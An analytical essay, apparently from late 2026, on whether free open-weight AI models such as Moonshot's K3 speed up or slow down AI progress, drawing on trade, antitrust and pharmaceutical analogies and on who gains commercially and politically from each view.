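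Even real dumping is not prohibited under these rules, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The governing article condemns dumping that causes injury, and the agreement regulates how governments may respond, mainly by imposing duties. The authorities must first establish that the domestic industry has been injured and that the dumped imports are a cause, according to the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing fast in July 2026, which would have made injury hard to prove. A duty on a free download would also be hard to collect.

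Galloway's accusation amounts to predatory pricing, a matter for competition law. An American appeals court considered the same accusation about Linux in 2006, after the programmer Daniel Wallace sued IBM, Red Hat and Novell. Wallace wanted to sell an operating system and complained that nobody could compete with a price of zero. Judge Frank Easterbrook (2006), in *Wallace, Daniel v. Int'l Business*, described predatory pricing as having three stages: prices fall, producers who can't make a profit leave, and the survivor then charges monopoly prices. Linux could never reach the last stage, because its licence keeps every later version free.

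K3 would fail this test too, but less clearly. Moonshot can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so it can't charge monopoly prices for K3. But K3's licence doesn't oblige Moonshot to give away its next model, and a model goes out of date much faster than an operating system. Moonshot could close its later models and raise prices if it outlasted the American labs, which are much richer, and then the other Chinese labs, several of which also publish weights.

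Easterbrook also considered whether free software would stop improving. He accepted that people might put less work into it without a reward, but thought paid software would then gain customers. People already bought Microsoft Office and Adobe Photoshop although free substitutes existed. The same should hold for AI, if labs that charge for their models can still afford to build better ones when the free models fall behind.

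Ball gave the export explanation little weight. In the post that onusoz reproduced, he guessed that 75 percent of the reason Beijing allowed such releases was "strategic blindness" and a failure to take advanced AI seriously. He attributed the remaining 25 percent to a lack of computing power to serve customers and China's usual strategy of aggressive exports.

Galloway's example of solar panels also fits Ball's conclusion badly. The United States imposed anti-dumping duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012, and several Western manufacturers went bankrupt. Yet during the 2010s the price of panels fell by about 90 percent, their efficiency kept rising, and installations grew greatly. Cheap exports changed which country led the industry but did not slow the technology's progress. Chinese manufacturers did charge for their panels, though, and reinvested the money.

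### Medicines

A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original and sells for much less. Qureshi compares frontier models to original drugs, open-weight models to generics, and training and experiments to laboratory work and clinical trials. If the analogy holds, cheap copies help today's users but harm future ones.

Developing a drug is costly, largely because most candidates fail. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated the cost in 2016 at $2.6 billion per approved drug, including failures and the cost of capital. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues put the average at $1.3 billion. Making one more pill is usually cheap, so without protection, a competitor could copy the drug and charge little more than the cost of making it, and the inventor could never recover the cost of the research.

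Patents solve this by giving the inventor the right to stop others from making the drug for 20 years from filing, of which perhaps 12 remain once the drug reaches the market. Drug companies depend on protection from copying far more than most other industries do. In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked American firms what share of their recent inventions they would not have developed without patents. Drug companies said about 60 percent, and office equipment makers said none.

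*Starving (or Fattening) the Golden Goose?* (2014), a study of the American market by Lee Branstetter, Chirantan Chatterjee and Matthew Higgins, also provides direct evidence for Qureshi's claim. It estimated that a 10 percent increase in the share of generics in one area of medicine reduced early-stage research in that area by 7.9 percent. But total drug development stayed fairly stable, and companies shifted some of their effort towards biological drugs, which are harder to copy. This supports Nayebi too, since the investment moved elsewhere and, in this case, stayed in research.

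Frontier labs have no equivalent of a 12-year drug patent. In the June essay that Willison excerpted, Ball wrote that they have a few months before competition reduces their margins. A drug that cost $2.6 billion and sold without competition for 12 years would need about $18 million of gross profit a month to recover that cost. GPT-5 would have needed $1.25 billion a month to recover $5 billion of research spending in its four months as OpenAI's flagship. If AI worked like medicine, private companies would hardly build frontier models at all, even without free rivals. Companies do build them, so the analogy must leave out something important.

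Part of the answer is that Moonshot had to train its own model, and K3 behaves differently from Fable 5 and scores lower. Generic makers can rely on the original company's trials, and a pharmacist can substitute their pills for the original. K3 is more like a rival drug that treats the same illness with a different molecule. Patents on the original don't prevent such drugs, which can be improvements. Pfizer's Lipitor was the fifth statin on the market and became the best-selling drug in the world. Moonshot resembles a company that develops a rival drug and then publishes the formula, and the firms that host K3 resemble the generic makers.

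Patent law gives the other labs no grounds to complain about that. As Easterbrook observed, patents and copyright allow inventors to charge more than the cost of a copy but don't require them to. A lab would have a better case if someone had taken its model's outputs unlawfully. The Microsoft letter recommends targeted legal remedies for such conduct, which it distinguishes from ordinary distillation.

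The drug industry does have one problem that closely resembles Ball's. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. One of the causes they proposed was that each new drug has to compete with a growing number of good, cheap, older drugs, which patents can't prevent. A new AI model likewise has to be better than the models already available for free, and new open-weight releases improve those every few months. So far, though, new frontier models have improved on older ones by much more than most new drugs do.

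### Choosing between the analogies

| | Compilers | Linux | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | spread over decades and many firms | about $11 billion by 2008, spread the same way | $1 billion to $3 billion per drug, before any sales | billions of dollars a year, mostly before release |
| Cost per use | almost nothing | almost nothing | usually small | substantial |
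| Who pays | makers of chips and devices | employers that use or sell computing | drug buyers, with public money for basic research | investors and customers |
| Whether free or cheap versions end improvement | no | no | research falls in the same field and rises in others | not by late 2026 |

Compilers and Linux are the best analogies for models that already exist, because the developer has already paid the fixed cost and cheaper access lets more people do more work, as FORTRAN did. Medicines are a closer analogy for the next frontier model, because someone has to commit a very large sum before knowing whether it will sell. AI also has a cost per use that none of these precedents matches, and that cost protects a lab that can run its models more cheaply than its rivals.

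The balance could shift if companies that profit from wider use of AI paid for frontier training. Bedor expects chip makers, startups, large AI customers and companies such as Google and Meta to have reasons to fund open models, and Nvidia already publishes some. OpenAI's research and development before GPT-5 cost about $15 billion a year. That is about 3 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue, which is about $463 billion at the rate of its latest quarter. Nvidia would have the same reason to fund a model that IBM had to fund FORTRAN. However, it would be competing with its own customers, and a free model might also run on other companies' chips.

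That solution works only while the cost stays manageable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the bill would reach about 40 percent of the same revenue in two years, and no company would spend that much on a complement and give it away. If efficiency gains kept the bill near its present size, chip and cloud companies could treat frontier models much as they treat compilers.

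## Who gains from each definition

Chip and cloud companies already campaign for free models, though they may never fund a free frontier model. Cheaper models bring these companies customers but take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two groups have commercial reasons to prefer different meanings of "accelerating AI".

If "accelerating AI" means spending on frontier training, anything that protects the closed labs' margins speeds AI up, and a government that wants fast AI should help protect those margins. The same government should leave free models alone or subsidise them if the phrase means the spread of existing capability, because anything that makes models cheaper would then speed AI up.

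### The open-weights letter and its signers

The best-known case for diffusion is the open letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The signers wrote about leadership rather than acceleration, and argued that American leadership would be "judged not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI reached every sector. They recommended that organisations keep the most capable models for problems that need them and run cheaper, specialised ones everywhere else. They wanted the government to support computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models.

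Twenty-five companies and organisations signed at first, and Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. In *AI is Oil, Not God*, published in Not Boring, Packy McCormick identified what many of them stood to gain. Nvidia sells chips and Dell sells machines that run models, and Microsoft builds models into its products. Hugging Face distributes open models. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back companies that use models or compete with the big labs. Software firms such as Box and Replit can offer more when capable models are cheap. McCormick approved of signing, which he called "a selfish act" that also happens to serve consumers and businesses.

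Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm Atreides Management signed the letter, wrote after K3's launch that it might be bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for "essentially every other company in the world". If labs have to sell tokens closer to cost, more of the money from AI goes to hardware makers. *Moonshot's Red Queen*, a post on the mtslive blog, objects that K3 is slow and offers less for its cost than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, a weakness Baker had acknowledged.

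Nvidia gains under either definition. Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that wider adoption of open models could increase chip sales, and Nvidia also sells chips for frontier training. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2* that Nvidia was in talks to provide a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI's planned data centre in southern Ohio. The project could cost more than $500 billion, including $350 billion for Nvidia's chips.

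Nvidia may be enthusiastic about diffusion largely because of who its customers are. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind and leaves Google out of the discussion.

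Commercial interest doesn't clearly explain every signature. Amazon and Google signed even though both have invested in Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes as the main customer for the AI chips they design. They also rent computing to companies that run open models, so they can gain from either Anthropic's growth or wider use of open models.

OpenAI's signature is the most surprising because its own head of strategic futures had called open-weight models decelerationist little more than a week earlier. The company signed the weekend after the letter appeared. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed that Google and OpenAI had left Anthropic alone to defend a business model that all three depend on.

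OpenAI's signature is compatible with Ball's view, since someone can think that free models reduce investment and still oppose banning them. The signature also reveals little about OpenAI's priorities. Mowshowitz thought the company gave up nothing by signing, and the signers did not promise to publish any weights of their own.

Start-ups had the most immediate stake. Huxiu reports that almost 200 of them had written to the White House two days before the letter, warning that a ban would kill American start-ups rather than Chinese companies. The founder of Particle, one of the start-ups, said a ban would leave them all having to buy from Anthropic.

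| Group | Main interest | Definition that suits it | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and their investors | high margins on closed models | frontier spending | OpenAI signed the letter |
| Nvidia and other hardware makers | sales of chips and machines | diffusion | frontier labs are among their largest customers |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft | cloud computing and products built on models | diffusion | they have invested in closed labs, and Google has its own closed model |
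| Software firms, start-ups and their backers | cheap models to build on | diffusion | they also gain when the best models improve |
| Chinese developers and government | foreign customers and cheap AI for industry | diffusion | they may have less reason to stay open once customers depend on them |

### Why China favours free models

Thompson argues in Stratechery that AI models complement what China makes. If a factory owner will pay $20,000 for a working robot and the AI that controls it costs $5,000, the robot's maker can charge at most $15,000. If the AI is free, the maker can charge the full $20,000. China leads in robotics and much of manufacturing, so it can profit from AI models that earn nothing themselves.

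Thompson points to a speech China's leader, Xi Jinping, gave the week K3 launched. Xi called for openness and described AI as moving "from the digital world into the physical world". Thompson also thinks China wants to weaken the American labs and keep the United States from gaining an advantage others can't match.

Chinese companies began releasing their models openly before the government had a visible strategy for open-source AI. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that they did so because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco area. As far as he knew, no senior Chinese leader had spoken publicly about open-source AI before Xi's speech. The national strategy therefore better explains why the companies still release open models than why they started.

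The Republican chairmen of two US House committees argue in a joint report of 20 November 2026 that China plans to make other countries dependent on its AI (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cite an order from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the chairmen, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidised computing. Artzi warns that outsiders probably can't establish how far the Chinese labs depend on the state.

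### The charge against Ball

Many critics attributed Ball's definition to his new employer. They included Stella Biderman, who heads the open-research group EleutherAI, and Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic. On this account, the company needs high margins to pay for its next model and hired Ball to say that progress requires them.

Zheng Ge, a legal scholar, developed the argument in the interview that Huxiu republished. Zheng accepted that open weights are decelerationist if the speed of AI means growth in the leading closed labs' capital spending, but argued that Ball had treated a problem for three labs' returns as a problem for AI as a whole. Zheng thought Ball's surprise at the accelerationists showed that "acceleration" in Silicon Valley means faster returns on capital rather than the spread of knowledge. Zheng did not address Ball's reason for caring about capital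 spending, which is that it may pay for better models.

The two also used "communism" differently. Zheng responded to the phrase "AI communism" by noting that the open-source movement is American, that Chinese developers use American licences, and that the defence contractor Palantir signed the open-weights letter. Those facts count against the claim that sharing software is communist, but Ball was warning about AI provided by the state.

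Events since July give this part of his post a little support, though they are still a long way from a state monopoly on AI. The letter's signers asked for public investment, and Mowshowitz relayed a report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had met several labs to discuss how American open models could catch up with China's.

Ball's defenders had three main pieces of evidence. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon replied that Ball had said the same things before joining the company. Ball reminded his critics that he had also argued for American open-source AI in 2024. And Boaz Barak, an OpenAI computer scientist, publicly disagreed with him, so OpenAI evidently tolerated more than one view.

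If roon is right, Ball did not form his opinion because of his job. The opinion may still have helped him get the job, because companies can hire people who already hold convenient views. The 2024 essays show that Ball was not hostile to open source, but he could still have thought that it reduces investment.

Ball's account of K3 also went against OpenAI's interest in one respect. Lambert warned that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to play down the best open models, but Ball called K3 very good and declined to dismiss it as a product of distillation.

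In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz wrote that some people who announce that Chinese models have caught up want to promote open models, some want to see OpenAI and Anthropic fall, and others want an argument against AI regulation.

### Why an interest is a reason to check

A speaker's motive affects how strongly their claim counts as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. If an expert with nothing at stake would make the claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, hearing it from that expert should raise the reader's estimate to 80 percent. A company spokesperson might make the same claim 95 percent of the time if it were true and 90 percent if it were false, which should raise the estimate to only 51 percent.

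Because the spokesperson has an interest in the claim, their statement is almost no evidence for it. The claim is still about as likely as it was before the statement, so a reader would need evidence against it to reject it.

An opponent's concession can be stronger evidence than an expert's opinion. If an opponent would concede a claim 40 percent of the time when it was true and 5 percent when it was false, the concession should raise an estimate of 50 percent to 89 percent. Lambert's concession that Ball was right about the economics is close to this case, especially as Interconnects signed the letter. But it was easier for him to make than it might have been, because he welcomes slower investment.

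Readers don't have to trust Ball to assess his economic argument, because they can examine prices, margins and budgets themselves. His choice of definition is harder to check, because no data can show that "accelerate" refers to investment. A speaker with a stake in the debate can therefore pick the convenient meaning without saying anything false. Readers can still check whether the speaker keeps the same definition when it stops being convenient.

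OpenAI's leaders do poorly on this test. A company that slowed its own frontier training would be decelerationist by the standard Ball applied to open weights. When a reporter asked Sam Altman in July whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, he replied, "I wouldn't use the word deceleration", and spoke of a need to "pace" AI as models became more capable. Altman isn't bound by Ball's definition. Ball signed the employees' letter about pacing the frontier, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so he doesn't treat speed at the frontier as the only good. But to use the term consistently, he would have to call pacing decelerationist too.

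Nvidia also supports diffusion mainly where someone else's product becomes free. The letter's signers praised competition and warned against dependence on a single provider. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, responded that he looked forward to the open-source release of Microsoft's Windows and Office and of CUDA, the software programmers use to run their code on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia keeps CUDA closed, though opening it would make it easier to run AI on other companies' chips, which would probably make AI cheaper and spread it further.

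As a test of his own, Ball asked whether the Silicon Valley leaders who had protested about Chinese models would be equally outraged by the Trump administration's ban on imports of advanced robots. Such a ban slows the spread of AI into factories, so a consistent supporter of diffusion should dislike it. Mowshowitz thought the ban was foolish but answered that nobody has to comment on every bad policy. Silence is weaker evidence than a company's treatment of its own products, because people stay silent for many reasons.

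No Chinese lab has yet had the best model in the world, which would be the hardest test of China's commitment to openness. There are early signs of how China might respond. The chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In July, days after Xi's speech, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, but in November it kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

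### Policies for Chinese open models

Ball had forecast that Washington would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating regulatory risk. Zheng and others read this as a recommendation, but Ball says he was not advocating it. The method works without a ban because a company's lawyers may tell its engineers not to build on a model now if they think the government might restrict it next year.

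The forecast was well grounded. Lambert quoted an Axios report that officials had considered several such measures in 2025, including an advisory about threats from Chinese labs and an order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. In September 2026, two security agencies and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which the House chairmen cite among their evidence. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

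Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, proposed a tariff on tokens. If it applied to Chinese models, a 10 percent rate would raise K3's cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index from $0.95 to about $1.05 and remove its small cost advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol.

But customs officers can tax only what crosses a border. An American host that has downloaded K3 produces the tokens in the United States, so the government would have to tax them by the origin of the model. Either way, users would pay more. The closed labs would gain only if those users switched to them or accepted higher prices from them, and the tax revenue would go to the Treasury rather than to research. A founder of e/acc can defend such a tariff much more easily if acceleration means frontier progress than if it means cheap and widely available AI.

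The House chairmen's report of 20 November doesn't fit either definition neatly. It makes twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product. The report also recommends an American open-weight initiative.

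The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) accepts the commercial case for open weights. It found that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and that no American open model competes at that price and performance. When the committee announced the report, it asked whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

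An American open model would solve that problem, but by Ball's reasoning it would be just as decelerationist as K3, because a free American model takes customers from OpenAI as easily as a free Chinese one. Barring Chinese models would protect the closed labs' margins, but the government would remove most of that protection if it also paid for a strong American replacement. The chairmen are mainly concerned with which country companies depend on, and the policy follows from that rather than from a view about capex.

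They base their warning on an analogy with the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying the two companies' cheap equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Models could be harder to trace, as the chairmen argue, because a developer can rename one and build it into another product. But Beijing can't raise the price of a copy that an American company has already downloaded. The company becomes dependent if it needs the next version, or if it is large enough to be charged under a licence like K3's.

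In a letter his office sent to Lutnick, Republican Senator Tom Cotton describes the same national interest from the American side. He wants as many American firms and researchers as possible to use AI, and foreign customers to build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies". The chairmen accuse Beijing of seeking much the same thing. Both governments favor diffusion most when it spreads their own country's models.

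Thompson would rather make American open models stronger. He proposes a law that would declare collecting training data fair use and, at least for American companies, bar terms of service that forbid distillation. American developers of open models now have to obey those terms, so some distill Chinese models that were themselves distilled from American ones. His law would let them distill the closed labs' models directly. It would also shorten the labs' lead and the time they have to earn back their research costs. Thompson accepts this because he expects the frontier labs to do well anyway.

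On 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He added that banning American businesses from using them would protect US AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He argued that a ban wouldn't stop criminals or foreign armies from using the models. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

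Zheng called this "selective deceleration", arguing that the burden falls almost entirely on Chinese companies and open models and never on Anthropic. That is partly fair, since controls on chips and distillation would slow Anthropic's rivals and extend its lead. But mandatory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models, and Amodei also signed the letter about pacing the frontier. Zheng also objects that testing costs would crush universities and small firms, but overlooks Amodei's support for proposals that exempt less capable models.

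### People who would welcome a slower frontier

Some participants, including Lambert and the machine-learning researcher Kirsch, welcomed a slower frontier and so saw Ball's argument as a reason to like open weights. Lambert also thinks that strong open models would keep power from concentrating in one or two labs. He expects the benefits of open models to arrive slowly, as businesses adapt them to their own work, but thinks they could be larger in the end.

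Joshua Achiam argued that if free models reduce the return on training hardware, supporters of a pause in AI development have a reason to back such models, because they want less frontier training. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), the AI developer James Betker favors both slower frontier progress and wider diffusion. Betker worries that two companies are racing ahead because of competition and the need to pay off their debts, and wants the government to slow them down. Betker also praises the companies that publish open weights.

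Many people who worry about advanced AI are less enthusiastic. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that some supporters of open weights suspect AI safety groups of leading the opposition, but that most of these groups have stayed neutral. Alexander is neutral too. He estimates closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives people time to prepare before a dangerous capability reaches everyone. He expects governments to act after the first serious misuse, and thinks fighting for a ban now would waste political support.

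That six-month gap complicates Achiam's advice. A strong open model may slow the frontier, but it also follows the frontier more closely. Suppose closed labs would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months and open models in 30. If open weights slow the frontier by 9 percent and cut the gap to four months, closed labs reach that capability in about 26.4 months and open models in about 30.4.

Someone who fears that a lab will lose control of its own model gains more than two months, while someone who fears that criminals will download the model gains less than two weeks and has only four months of warning instead of six. Lambert recognises the second danger and favours keeping the very best models closed for several months before comparable open ones appear.

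### Ownership and control

Other critics think that both definitions leave out who controls AI. Tim Scott, who writes for the news site Truthout, argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) that the open-weights letter and the employees' letter about pacing lead to the same two-tier arrangement, in which a small group of companies would own the most powerful systems. In his view, following the open-weights letter would embed AI more deeply in the economy and public life, while following the employees' letter could make a few frontier companies indispensable in defining the dangers and writing the rules.

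Zheng more broadly accuses both accelerationists and the effective altruists who worry about AI of believing that a technical elite should decide and that democratic debate is an obstacle. This is unfair to the signers of the pacing letter, who asked an elected government to act. It better describes the dispute as a whole, in which most of the prominent participants were people who build, sell or invest in AI.

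McCormick would answer that selfish companies can still serve the public when they compete. Competition between hosts does lower prices, and an open-weight model gives its users some independence, because its developer can't withdraw a copy they have already downloaded. But it doesn't give them much say over the rest of the system. A hospital that runs K3 on rented machines no longer has to accept OpenAI's prices, though it still pays a cloud company for the accelerators and had no say in how Moonshot trained the model.
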